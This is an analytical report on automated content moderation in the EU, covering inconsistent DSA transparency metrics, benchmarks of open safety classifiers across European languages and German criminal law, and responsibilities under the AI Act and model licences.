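s = (1 − A) / ((1 − R) + R(1 − P) / P)

The numerator is the share of all items that the system got wrong. The denominator is the number of mistakes, both misses and false flags, per real violation. For TikTok, this gives 0.082 divided by 0.085, or about 96%. The formula works only if a platform took all three figures from the same set of items. Rounding also makes the results approximate, especially for LinkedIn and Pinterest.

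| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | About 75% |
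| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | About 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | About 59% |

The platforms evidently didn't measure the same thing. It is hard to believe that 96% of what people post on TikTok breaks its rules, so TikTok probably tested its system mostly on videos that its software had flagged or its moderators had already found. Recall measured on those videos leaves out violations that nobody noticed. The figures for Pinterest and X may have the same problem.

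Facebook's implied share is much closer to the share expected in a sample of ordinary posts. If Meta used such a sample, Facebook's recall of 0.52 might reflect a harder test, and its classifiers could be as good as TikTok's. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though, by its own count, its classifiers missed nearly half of the violations.

Snapchat reported a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.84. These figures can't all describe the same set of items, because with that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least about 0.90. Snapchat may have averaged the results of several classifiers or used different samples for different measures.

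YouTube's recall of 0.0015 for user content means that its systems caught 15 of every 10,000 violations. Its accuracy was 98.9%, about what a system that flagged nothing would have scored on the same items. It reported a recall of 0.9996 for ads. One possible explanation is that YouTube counted a violation as found only if software removed it with no human involvement. But that fits poorly with YouTube's reports, which attribute a much larger share of removals to automation than its database entries do. These figures aren't enough to tell whether the classifier is failing or YouTube is counting in an unusual way.

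Before the templates, Meta used a different indicator, the "automation overturn rate", which is the percentage of automatic actions that it later reversed. For the first half of 2025, Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives a rate of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For posts and other unpaid content on Facebook, the rates by language ranged from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese. The combined rate is lower than the rate for any single language, perhaps because it also covers other actions, such as closing fake accounts.

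Meta calls the overturn rate only an approximate indicator, since some reversals don't correct errors and some errors are never reversed. A wrongful removal will usually look correct if the user doesn't complain. In the same six months, Facebook received about 2.25 million complaints about removed posts and other unpaid content, and restored about 786,000 items after complaints, or roughly 35 for every 100 complaints. People who complain are more likely than others to have a good case, so this isn't the error rate for all removals, but it suggests that some users who didn't complain had one too. The high Maltese rate might be due to a weak classifier or to users who complain more often.

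Facebook's later precision of 0.96 is close to the 95.9% left after subtracting the earlier 4.1% from 100%. Meta may have based its precision figure on reversals, which would mean it counted wrongful removals that nobody challenged as correct. The match could also be a coincidence, because the figures cover different periods and services.

### Countries in place of languages

Several platforms also failed to provide the required language breakdown. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages, and X for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country.

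Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content and used countries as a proxy. Country is a poor proxy in Belgium, which has three official languages, and country figures can't show whether a classifier does worse on Hungarian posts in Romania than on Romanian ones. Pinterest reported nothing by language. It has a better reason, as Trujillo and colleagues suggest, because its content is mostly visual and the template excludes violations that lie only in an image. But pins can carry text, so this doesn't explain why it reported no figures at all by language.

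For half of these services, readers therefore can't find out whether Greek users suffer more wrongful removals than German users. The language figures that do exist have the same problem as the overall figures, because each platform chose its own test set.

### Reports that conflict with the public database

The database should provide a partial check on the reports. Platforms have to send it a statement for each removal, so the number of removals in the database should roughly match the number in the reports. But the database can't be used to confirm a classifier's precision or recall, because it contains neither the removed posts nor the violations that stayed online.

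Trujillo and colleagues compared the actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms.

| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the reports (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| X | None | 20.87 |
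| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| YouTube, ads | 48.98 | 48.25 |

YouTube reported about 176 times as many actions on user content as it entered in the database. X reported nearly 21 million such actions and entered none. Snapchat, by contrast, entered 1.76 million removals that followed users' notices of illegal content, but listed 2,961 in its report.

The two records are also inconsistent about automation. Facebook and Instagram reported relying heavily on automated moderation, but neither marked any database entry as fully automated. X marked almost all of its entries as involving no automation, which the researchers consider implausible because X usually acted on the same day the user posted the content.

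Many entries also arrived late. The median time to reach the database was 31 days for X's entries and nearly 18 days for TikTok's.

Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which record is right. A platform may have used different counting methods, cut-off dates or interpretations of the rules for each, and comparing the records wouldn't reveal an action that the platform left out of both. The gaps still make either source unreliable on its own for comparing platforms. The researchers recommend that the Commission define terms such as "solely automated" more precisely and have software check each report for formatting errors before publication. Those changes would make the reports easier to compare, but a platform could still submit a correctly formatted recall figure from an unrepresentative test.

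A platform that runs its own frozen copy of an open-weights classifier can avoid some of these problems if it uses one log of its decisions for both the database and the report. If a platform uses a vendor's model that changes during the reporting period, one published figure may combine the results of several versions.

### AliExpress and the flattering metric

Relying on a poor measure of moderation can be expensive. On 20 July 2026, the Commission fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million, the largest penalty so far under the DSA (Corder, 2026). The fine was for breaching the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, not for faulty transparency reports. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the company had neither properly assessed the risk that illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products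 would spread on its service nor taken effective measures against it.

The EU's case against AliExpress partly concerned how the company judged its own moderation. The Next Web's *The EU just fined AliExpress €550M, its biggest DSA penalty yet* reports that AliExpress relied on a single metric that made its results look better than they were, while its own tests gave different results. According to Retail Insight Network's *EU fines AliExpress €550m*, the company also overestimated its system for detecting and removing illegal products because it ignored how few moderators it had for the amount of content they had to review. Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026) reports that traders got around the system and listed products that AliExpress later removed as counterfeit.

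The finding about staff matters to any platform that sends flagged content to human moderators. In the worked example, the classifier flags 144,500 posts and finds 90% of the violations. If the moderators can read only half of the flagged posts, chosen at random, the platform will act on at most 45% of the violations. It could still accurately report 90% recall for the classifier while more than half of the violations stayed online. The platform should therefore measure the recall of the whole process, including the queue, as well as the classifier's.

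Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) concludes that platforms need robust evidence and meaningful metrics to show that their measures work. For a classifier, that would mean at least reporting precision and recall together, saying where the test posts came from, and disclosing any internal test that contradicts the headline figure.

The Commission gave AliExpress until 20 October 2026 to submit a plan for fixing the breaches. It took into account that the infringements had continued until at least June 2025, but also that the DSA was still fairly new. In a statement quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU turns to online marketplaces after record AliExpress fine*, AliExpress called the decision disproportionate and said the fine ignored its "sound risk management framework" and the improvements it had made. The company told DW it planned to appeal, so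 the EU's courts may have to decide how good a platform's evidence about its own moderation needs to be.

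## How well do open classifiers judge European languages and laws?

A platform that has not tested a classifier on its own posts has to rely on published results, most of which come from tests on English conversations with chatbots. The best open classifiers do well on these tests, but separate results are hard to find for most of the EU's official languages. When researchers asked open models to apply German criminal law to real posts, the models made too many mistakes to decide cases alone.

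### What the benchmarks contain

*Shieldstral* reports the widest comparison, in which Mistral tested its own model against ten others. They include Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety. Eleven of the 13 text collections are only in English. Most consist of requests to a chatbot, its replies, or both.

The table gives F1 scores in percent for five of the models, from the paper and from Mistral's model card.

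| Test | What it contains | Shieldstral (3B) | gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | Qwen3Guard (8B) | Nemotron 3.5 (4B) | Llama Guard 4 (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Users' messages to a chatbot, in English | 84.1 | 79.8 | 75.6 | 72.2 | 51.0 |
| BeaverTails | Chatbot replies, in English | 85.0 | 83.8 | 85.9 | 83.3 | 69.8 |
| PolyGuard prompts | Requests to a chatbot, in 17 languages | 84.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 | 80.5 | 62.1 |
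| RTP-LX prompts | Toxic and harmless text, in 28 languages | 70.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 | 86.1 | 43.9 |
| Violent threats | Short texts written by a language model | 91.9 | 98.4 | 79.2 | 96.5 | 46.7 |

Shieldstral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard both average 84.9% across all the text tests, although gpt-oss-safeguard is nearly seven times larger. But Shieldstral is four points ahead on ToxicChat and almost 14 points behind on the RTP-LX prompts. Mistral chose the settings for its rivals' models, so platforms should treat small differences with caution.

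The test in the last row is easier than our football forum's job, although that row looks the most useful to the forum. Mistral had a language model write examples of threats and contrast them with examples from a neighbouring category, genocide. A model that can tell those apart may still confuse a threat with a warning about somebody else's threat. Llama Guard 4, which mainly applies its own categories, scores badly partly because the contrasting examples are unsafe too.

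The same test suggests that gpt-oss-safeguard works better with narrow rules than with broad ones. It scored 90.1% on hate speech and 94.5% on discrimination, but only 65.0% when Mistral combined the two into one question about attacks on groups. The contrasting examples also changed, so the wording of the rule may not explain the whole drop.

Shieldstral averaged 83.8% across three image collections, compared with 77.6% for the next best model. On UnsafeBench, one of the three, Shieldstral scored 81.8% and Llama Guard 4 scored 30.8%.

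### Seven of the EU's 24 languages

Mistral lists 12 supported languages for Shieldstral. Seven are official EU languages: Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. The list omits the other 17 official EU languages, including Polish, Romanian, Greek and Swedish. The model will still return a score for a post in an unlisted language such as Polish.

The paper breaks down its two multilingual collections by language. These are the F1 scores for prompts, in percent.

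| Language | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard | Qwen3Guard | Nemotron 3.5 | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.4 | 87.7 | 85.6 | 88.7 | 56.9 |
| French | 85.6 | 86.2 | 81.9 | 86.9 | 51.1 |
| Italian | 85.9 | 86.3 | 82.5 | 84.8 | 49.0 |
| Spanish | 86.8 | 87.2 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 49.8 |
| Languages without their own row | 68.7 | 82.3 | 68.0 | 83.7 | 48.0 |

Shieldstral scores about five points lower in the other three large EU languages than in English, and nearly 23 points lower in the pooled group. Nemotron and gpt-oss-safeguard score only about five points lower in the pooled group than in English. A platform with users across central and eastern Europe would therefore have reason to choose one of those two, even though Shieldstral leads in English.

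The pooled row combines languages from inside and outside the EU, so a Hungarian platform can't use it to judge how well any of these models classifies Hungarian text. German, Dutch and Portuguese have no row of their own either, although Mistral lists all three as supported. The gap disappears for chatbot replies, where Shieldstral scores 88.5% in the pooled group and 88.4% in English. Posts by ordinary users are probably more like the prompts, since people write both and use slang and abbreviations.

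A platform may be able to recover some of the loss. Mistral used a threshold of 0.5 for every language. If Shieldstral scores violations lower in Czech than in English, a lower threshold for Czech would find more of them. The platform would need labelled Czech posts to choose that threshold. With 200 real violations, it could estimate a recall of around 80% to within about six percentage points.

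OpenAI has tested gpt-oss-safeguard in several languages, but only as a chatbot. OpenAI warns in its technical report that these results don't directly measure how well the model classifies content under a written policy. Mistral says it is still working on Shieldstral's language coverage.

Mistral also reports no results for any dialect, so an operator whose members write in Bavarian or Sicilian would have to build a test from their posts. The test should include friendly insults as well as hostile ones, because a model trained on the standard language may misclassify both.

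### Real posts, in English

The most useful recent evidence on ordinary social media posts comes from Bluesky, a network similar to X that publishes its moderators' decisions. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Naveed and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models and four proprietary ones on 3,306 posts. None of the seven was a dedicated safety classifier, but one was gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI used to make the smaller of its two gpt-oss-safeguard models.

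The researchers gave each model Bluesky's one-sentence definition of rudeness, intolerance or threats and asked for a yes or no. They compared the answers with the decisions of Bluesky's moderators. For rudeness, two of the researchers also judged the posts.

The open models found 81% to 97% of the violations and allowed 91% to 100% of the harmless posts. The proprietary models found 72% to 98% and allowed 93% to 99%. gpt-oss-20b and NVIDIA's open Nemotron Nano each found 94% of the threats, while OpenAI's older proprietary GPT-4o found 72%. A platform can therefore keep posts on its own machines without using a much worse model, at least in English.

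The test was easier than daily moderation. It covered only text and left out replies and posts with links. For the figures on rudeness, the researchers used only posts on which all three human judges agreed, which removed many of the difficult cases. Over the full set, the judges agreed with one another on 83% to 92% of posts. The researchers also excluded 60 results where gpt-oss-20b was still reasoning when it reached the length limit and so gave no answer, but a live platform would still have to decide what to do with those posts.

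Because violations are rare, even these results would mean many false positives across a whole platform. The researchers first collected 4.3 million English text posts, of which Bluesky's moderators had labelled only 33 as threats. gpt-oss-20b wrongly flagged 1% of harmless posts, which would be about 43,000 of the 4.3 million. The moderators probably missed many threats, and the sample was too small to distinguish a 1% error rate from 0.5%. But a platform would clearly need a more precise second check before removing anything.

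### When models disagree about the same sentence

Two models can have similar accuracy and still make different mistakes. On the Bluesky posts about intolerance, gpt-oss-20b and Nemotron Nano gave different answers for 11% of posts. For threats, they differed on 3%.

Fasching and Lelkes (2025) studied such disagreements in *Model-Dependent Moderation* by comparing how seven leading models judged hate speech about 125 groups. They found systematic differences in each model's threshold for labeling content as hate speech. The researchers argue that moderation will appear arbitrary to users if the outcome depends on which system a platform uses.

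For example, the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, describes a test sentence that used a slur for a group but called its members great people. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's hosted moderation service still treated the slur as harmful, while other systems seemed to give more weight to the positive message.

Either approach could be right for some platform. A children's game might ban a slur in every context, while a forum for the group it targets might allow members to use it about themselves. A policy-following classifier lets the operator write down which approach it wants. If the written rule is only "no hate speech", the model's training will determine whether such uses are allowed, and replacing the model may change the forum's policy without anyone deciding to. An operator can check for this by running both models on a few thousand old posts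 and reading those they classify differently.

Disagreement about a statute is harder to excuse than disagreement about platform rules. Two platforms may have different rules on slurs, but if they apply the same German law to the same post in the same context and reach opposite answers, at least one is wrong.

### A broken rule and a broken law

The DSA treats content as illegal if it breaks EU law or a member state's law that complies with EU law. Recognising hate or insults is not enough for a classifier to identify illegal content, because under national criminal laws, illegality also depends on who the target is, what the author knew and whether freedom of expression protects the statement.

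*MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026) describes a six-step test for insult and defamation that an earlier team derived from sections 185 to 187 of the German criminal code. This section applies the test to two invented posts on a German football forum.

| Question | "The referee is a blind idiot who ruined the final" | "The referee took €5,000 from the home club before the final" |
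|---|---|---|
| Is the target a living person or a specific group? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the post disparage the target? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it an opinion or a factual claim? | Opinion | Factual claim, so the test stops |
| Is it a taboo-breaking insult meant only to defame? | Probably not | |
| Does it contribute to a topic of public interest? | Arguably | |
| Does it go beyond plausible criticism, mainly to offend? | Probably not | |
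| Result | Usually not punishable | Depends on evidence outside the post |

A forum that bans insults would remove the first post, although the post is probably lawful. The second contains no rude words and might get a low score from an insult classifier, but it could be a crime. Under section 186, an author can be guilty if a disparaging claim cannot be proven true. Section 187 carries a higher penalty if the author knew the claim was false. No model can determine from the post whether the referee took the money or what the author knew.

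Gnadt and colleagues see less practical value in searching automatically for insults than for incitement to hatred, because prosecutors usually act on insults only if the victim asks them to, but pursue incitement on their own initiative.

A post that calls for violence against a protected group may still not be illegal incitement under German law. Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, discusses a post that calls ethnic Germans subhuman "potatoes" who deserve to be wiped out. Section 130 of the criminal code can protect the majority population, but the offence also requires that the post be capable of disturbing the public peace. Von Cossel argues that this one isn't, because the majority doesn't face a realistic threat of exclusion. Almost any platform would remove the post under its own rules, but on von Cossel's reading, a platform that told the user the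 post was illegal under section 130 would be mistaken.

### How models do on German criminal law

*A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020) reported a model with an F1 of 39% for identifying posts punishable under the EU's framework on incitement. The model flagged one post that attacked no group and another about a group that the law doesn't protect. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024) found that newer language models often relied on what they had learned in training instead of the text of a law, even when researchers supplied it.

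Gnadt and colleagues tested four general open models on 3,263 German tweets, about 13% of which were punishable under the six-step test. They tried 28 ways of prompting each model, some with only the names of the offences and others with the full test and examples. The table below shows each model's best result as approximate numbers per 1,000 tweets, of which 130 would be punishable. The last row is a crude baseline that gives each tweet the label of the most similarly worded training tweet.

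| Method | Punishable tweets found | Punishable tweets missed | Other tweets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 96 | 34 | 120 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, a smaller version | 81 | 49 | 156 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 55 | 75 | 108 |
| EuroLLM, 22 billion | 96 | 34 | 438 |
| Copying the most similar tweet | 47 | 83 | 73 |

Even the best model missed about a quarter of the punishable tweets, and more than half of the tweets it flagged were not punishable. The researchers recommend using such models to sort posts for human review, not to moderate alone. EuroLLM, which its developers built for European languages, found as many punishable tweets as the larger Gemma but flagged half of the lawful ones, which suggests that a model can know a language without understanding the country's law.

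A larger model doesn't solve the problem either. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did worse than three of the four open models when it received only the titles of the offences. When it also received some examples and the test was broken into separate steps, it came close to the larger Gemma. The researchers switched off the open models' extended reasoning, so a model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons before it answers, might do better than these results suggest.

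In Von Cossel's tests on incitement, the models also flagged too many posts. On 868 German posts, six models with a short instruction found 89% to 100% of the punishable ones, but only 28% to 37% of the posts they flagged were punishable. Some models flagged posts about Holocaust denial, which falls under a different subsection from the one they were supposed to apply. Adding definitions and step-by-step instructions raised precision substantially for only one model, Mistral Large, which then missed more violations.

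In the method that worked best, a legal researcher set out the offence as a tree of yes-or-no questions. The language model answered each question separately, and ordinary software made the final decision by combining the answers according to the statute. With Mistral Large, this raised precision from 35% to 86% and left recall at 89%.

The improvement depends heavily on the model. For gpt-oss-120b, the general model that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard is built on, precision rose from 34% to 75% but recall fell from 95% to 50%. If a model wrongly answers "no" to one essential question, the software rejects the whole case. The gains also looked smaller against a legal expert's labels than against laypeople's. On the 102 posts the expert labelled, only nine of which were punishable, the best precision was 62%. Von Cossel works for the company behind the method as well as for a Max Planck institute,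 so an independent test would be valuable.

With the separate answers, a platform could also specify in its statement of reasons which element of the offence the post met. A reviewer could correct one answer without redoing the whole analysis.

### Helping people report illegal posts

Language models can also help users report a post, since under the DSA, a notice should explain why the content is illegal. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 people in Germany. Each person saw a feed of 12 invented posts, two of them illegal under German law, and had to choose the right legal provision and give reasons.

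A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third saw one suggested provision with a short justification, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions. Each person with AI help got correct advice on one illegal post and deliberately wrong advice on the other. The researchers wrote the mistakes themselves, so the study measures how people respond to bad advice, not how often a model gives it.

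| | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision when the advice was correct | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Right provision when the advice was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the advice was correct | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The difference with correct advice could be due to chance, but the difference with wrong advice is far too large for that. People were most easily misled when the AI suggested a provision close to the right one, such as public incitement to crime in place of incitement to hatred. Neither kind of help reliably improved the reasons people wrote. The balanced arguments also did not make people less likely to choose removal when the AI suggested too broad an offence.

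The participants were ordinary users, so the figures may not apply to trained moderators. Still, gpt-oss-safeguard normally gives a single verdict with supporting reasoning, which is the riskier format. An operator could instead prompt it for the best argument on each side. The extra half-minute per case would be worthwhile for a legal notice, but not for obvious spam.

### Does retraining on local data close the gap?

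Retraining can help a small model considerably, but it may also change which mistakes the model makes. Gnadt and colleagues retrained the smaller Gemma on their labelled tweets, adjusting only a small number of added parameters. Per 1,000 tweets, the retrained model wrongly flagged about 24 lawful ones, down from 156 with the best prompt. But it found only 56 of the 130 punishable tweets, down from 81. Its overall score, the average of the F1 for punishable and other tweets, was 74%, slightly higher than that of the much larger Gemma with its best retrieved examples.

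The retrained model would be a reasonable choice for a forum that removes posts automatically and worries most about removing lawful ones. The prompted version is probably better for a forum that sends flagged posts to moderators, because it misses fewer violations. A forum could also turn the retrained model's answers into scores, as Shieldstral does, and lower the threshold, which might catch some of the violations it misses.

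Retraining also helps models apply a community's own rules. Chou and colleagues summarise an experiment by Zhan and colleagues on 15 Reddit communities. For each community, the researchers trained small open models on 8,000 comments, half of which moderators had removed. The retrained models were right about 73% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, they did 11.5% better than larger models without retraining. They still made many mistakes, though some of these may have been inconsistent decisions by the moderators.

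An established platform may already have thousands of such decisions. If it doesn't, the labels will probably cost more than the computing. The German collection contains roughly 420 punishable tweets. If one in 100 posts on a forum broke the rule, its staff would have to read about 42,000 randomly chosen posts to find that many, which would take around 700 hours at a minute per post. They could save time by reading the posts that an existing classifier scores highest, but the new model's training data would then include few of the violations that the old one misses.

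Methods that take less work than retraining may be enough. Gnadt and colleagues got their highest score, 75%, without any retraining, by giving the larger Gemma the same eight examples with each request. They still needed labelled tweets to find the eight that worked best. Von Cossel's tree took about three hours to build and another four to five to refine on about 50 test cases. A platform would have to repeat that work for each offence and whenever the courts changed their interpretation.

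Labels based on one country's law also don't transfer to another country that shares its language. A model retrained on German criminal law may handle the language of an Austrian's post well but still classify it under the wrong statute. A small platform with members in several countries would do better to retrain the model on the platform's own rules and ask a lawyer about the few cases where illegality matters.

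## Who is responsible for an open model under the AI Act and its licence?

If the football forum retrains Shieldstral and the new version removes lawful posts, members can complain to the forum but not to Mistral. The DSA puts duties on the platform and none on the developer of its classifier. The AI Act does put duties on developers, but it reduces them for open-source models, and its strictest rules don't cover ordinary moderation.

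### From the developer to the platform

The AI Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI model or system and places it on the EU market, or puts it into use, under its own name. A deployer uses a system for professional purposes. The Act also distinguishes models from systems. Shieldstral's weights are a model, which becomes part of a system when the forum adds software that collects posts, applies a threshold and removes posts that score above it. An organisation that builds a system for its own use counts as a provider, so the forum is probably both provider and deployer of its moderation system.

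Mistral's model may pass through two other parties before it reaches the forum. A repository such as Hugging Face stores models for download, and a specialist firm may retrain the model, perhaps on football slang, and pass on the new version.

| Who | Duties under the AI Act for ordinary moderation | Duties under the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Some, if the model counts as general-purpose | None for the model |
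| Repository | None for models that others upload | Those of a hosting service |
| Firm that retrains the model | Those of a model provider, but only after very heavy retraining | None, unless it also runs a platform |
| Platform | Support staff's AI literacy | All those for a service of its type and size |

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository remains the provider, and the repository's position follows from this rule.

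The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI but does not require them to guarantee any particular level. The forum could meet this literacy duty by teaching moderators what a score of 0.82 means and which posts the classifier tends to get wrong.

A further duty may apply if the forum has gpt-oss-safeguard draft its explanations to members. Providers of systems that generate text must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, but a system that writes the first draft probably does more than that.

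### Is a safety classifier a general-purpose model?

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's guidelines add a rough test. As The Stack, a technology news site, reported, they cover models that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A common estimate of training compute for a language model is

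C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data.

The larger gpt-oss-safeguard easily passes the compute test. OpenAI has said that training gpt-oss-120b, the general model on which the classifier is based, took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 30 times the threshold. The classifier also writes out its reasoning and can follow almost any written policy, so it probably counts as general-purpose.

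OpenAI could hardly avoid this by arguing that it had narrowed the model to one task. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the guidelines treat a model as the same model even after its developer changes it, including by fine-tuning.

A 3-billion-parameter model could fall on either side of the 10²³ FLOP threshold, which it would reach after training on about 5.6 trillion tokens. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the guidelines' eight examples have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Shieldstral's safety training contributes very little. If its 54 million samples averaged 500 tokens each, one pass would take about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.5% of the threshold. Whether the model reaches the threshold depends almost entirely on how much training the underlying language model had.

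Even above the threshold, Shieldstral might be too narrow to qualify as general-purpose. Under the guidelines, a model trained only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. Shieldstral likewise only answers yes or no to questions about a document. However, those questions can be about almost anything, and if Mistral started from one of its own general models, the classifier might count as a version of that model. Shieldstral is probably outside the definition, but a lawyer could reasonably disagree. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines are not binding, that each model needs its own assessment, and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

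### What the open-source exemption removes

A provider of a general-purpose model normally has four main duties: to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers are exempt from the first two if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times the estimate for gpt-oss-120b.

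If gpt-oss-safeguard is general-purpose, OpenAI must have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The exemption removes the duty that would help the forum most, which is to inform companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations. OpenAI and Mistral have published much of this information voluntarily, but a smaller developer could release a classifier with almost none.

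Meta could not use the exemption for Llama Guard 4, because its licence restricts companies above a certain number of users, and the guidelines don't accept such licences. If Llama Guard 4 counts as general-purpose, Meta must therefore provide more documentation than OpenAI. Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply, because it released the model before these duties began in August 2025.

The Commission could not enforce the duties at first. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

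### When retraining makes someone a provider

The law firm Slaughter and May explains that a company retraining another developer's general-purpose model can become a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the retraining has to use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it can use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for a model without systemic risk.

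If the forum retrained Shieldstral on 5,000 posts of 200 tokens each, it would use about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the limit is nearly two million times higher. A company would need about 1.9 trillion tokens of training data to reach the limit with a model of that size. Even then, according to Orrick, its duties would cover only the modification.

The rule spares small platforms paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of how much a classifier's behaviour has changed. Gnadt and colleagues substantially changed both error rates of a small model using a tiny fraction of its original training compute. After such a change, the developer's published error rates no longer describe the model, and the AI Act doesn't require anyone to replace them.

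### Moderation is not a high-risk use

The Act imposes much heavier duties on high-risk systems, including requirements for risk management, human oversight and accuracy. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Online content moderation is not on the list. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommendation systems of very large social media platforms, but the final Act does not include them.

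A moderation tool can still become high-risk because of how its owner uses it. Annex III covers systems that decide whether to end work-related contracts or that monitor people's behaviour at work, so it would probably cover a classifier that a delivery platform used on couriers' messages to decide whose contracts to end. It would probably also cover Shieldstral if a recruitment firm used it to screen applicants' old posts.

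The list also includes systems that help courts interpret facts and law, and systems used in similar ways in alternative dispute resolution. The Act's recitals limit the second group to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. A DSA dispute body can't bind the platform, so its use of a classifier is probably outside that group.

The July amendments postponed the high-risk rules.

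| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

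Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider of a high-risk system will need a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical help they will give. The amended Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose model. On the analysis above, the recruitment firm would need an agreement with OpenAI to use gpt-oss-safeguard but probably not with Mistral to use Shieldstral. It is hard to see how such an agreement would be made for a model that anyone can download without contacting the developer.

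### What the licences allow

Unlike gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral, which use Apache 2.0, Llama Guard 4 has Meta's Llama 4 Community License, which comes with an acceptable use policy.

| | Apache 2.0 | Llama 4 Community License |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Any | Any that the acceptable use policy doesn't prohibit |
| Very large companies | No special terms | Those with over 700 million monthly users at the model's release need Meta's permission |
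| Companies based in the EU | No special terms | No rights to multimodal models |
| Passing on a modified version | Include the licence and mark changed files | Include the licence, display "Built with Llama" and start the model's name with "Llama" |
| Warranty | None | None |
| Claims by third parties | User need not compensate the developer | User must compensate Meta for claims arising from its use |

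The exclusion almost certainly covers Llama Guard 4. The acceptable use policy withholds rights to "any multimodal models included in Llama 4" from individuals who live in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there, and Llama Guard 4 processes both images and text. Meta could say it meant only its general models, but the wording has no such limit. A company in Munich that runs a forum should not download it, even to check only text. A company based in Manchester can use it, since the UK is outside the EU.

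The Munich forum could instead use an earlier Llama Guard model that handles only text, since the exclusion doesn't apply to those. The exclusion also doesn't apply to end users of products that contain a multimodal Llama model, so the forum could probably buy moderation from an American company that runs Llama Guard 4. However, the policy doesn't make clear whether a business customer is an "end user".

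This exclusion could also shift duties under the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, if a developer explicitly excludes EU use, a company that still builds the model into a system for the EU market becomes the model's provider. Meta has excluded companies based in the EU but not all use there, so it would struggle to rely on this rule when an American company lawfully sells a Llama-based product to Europeans.

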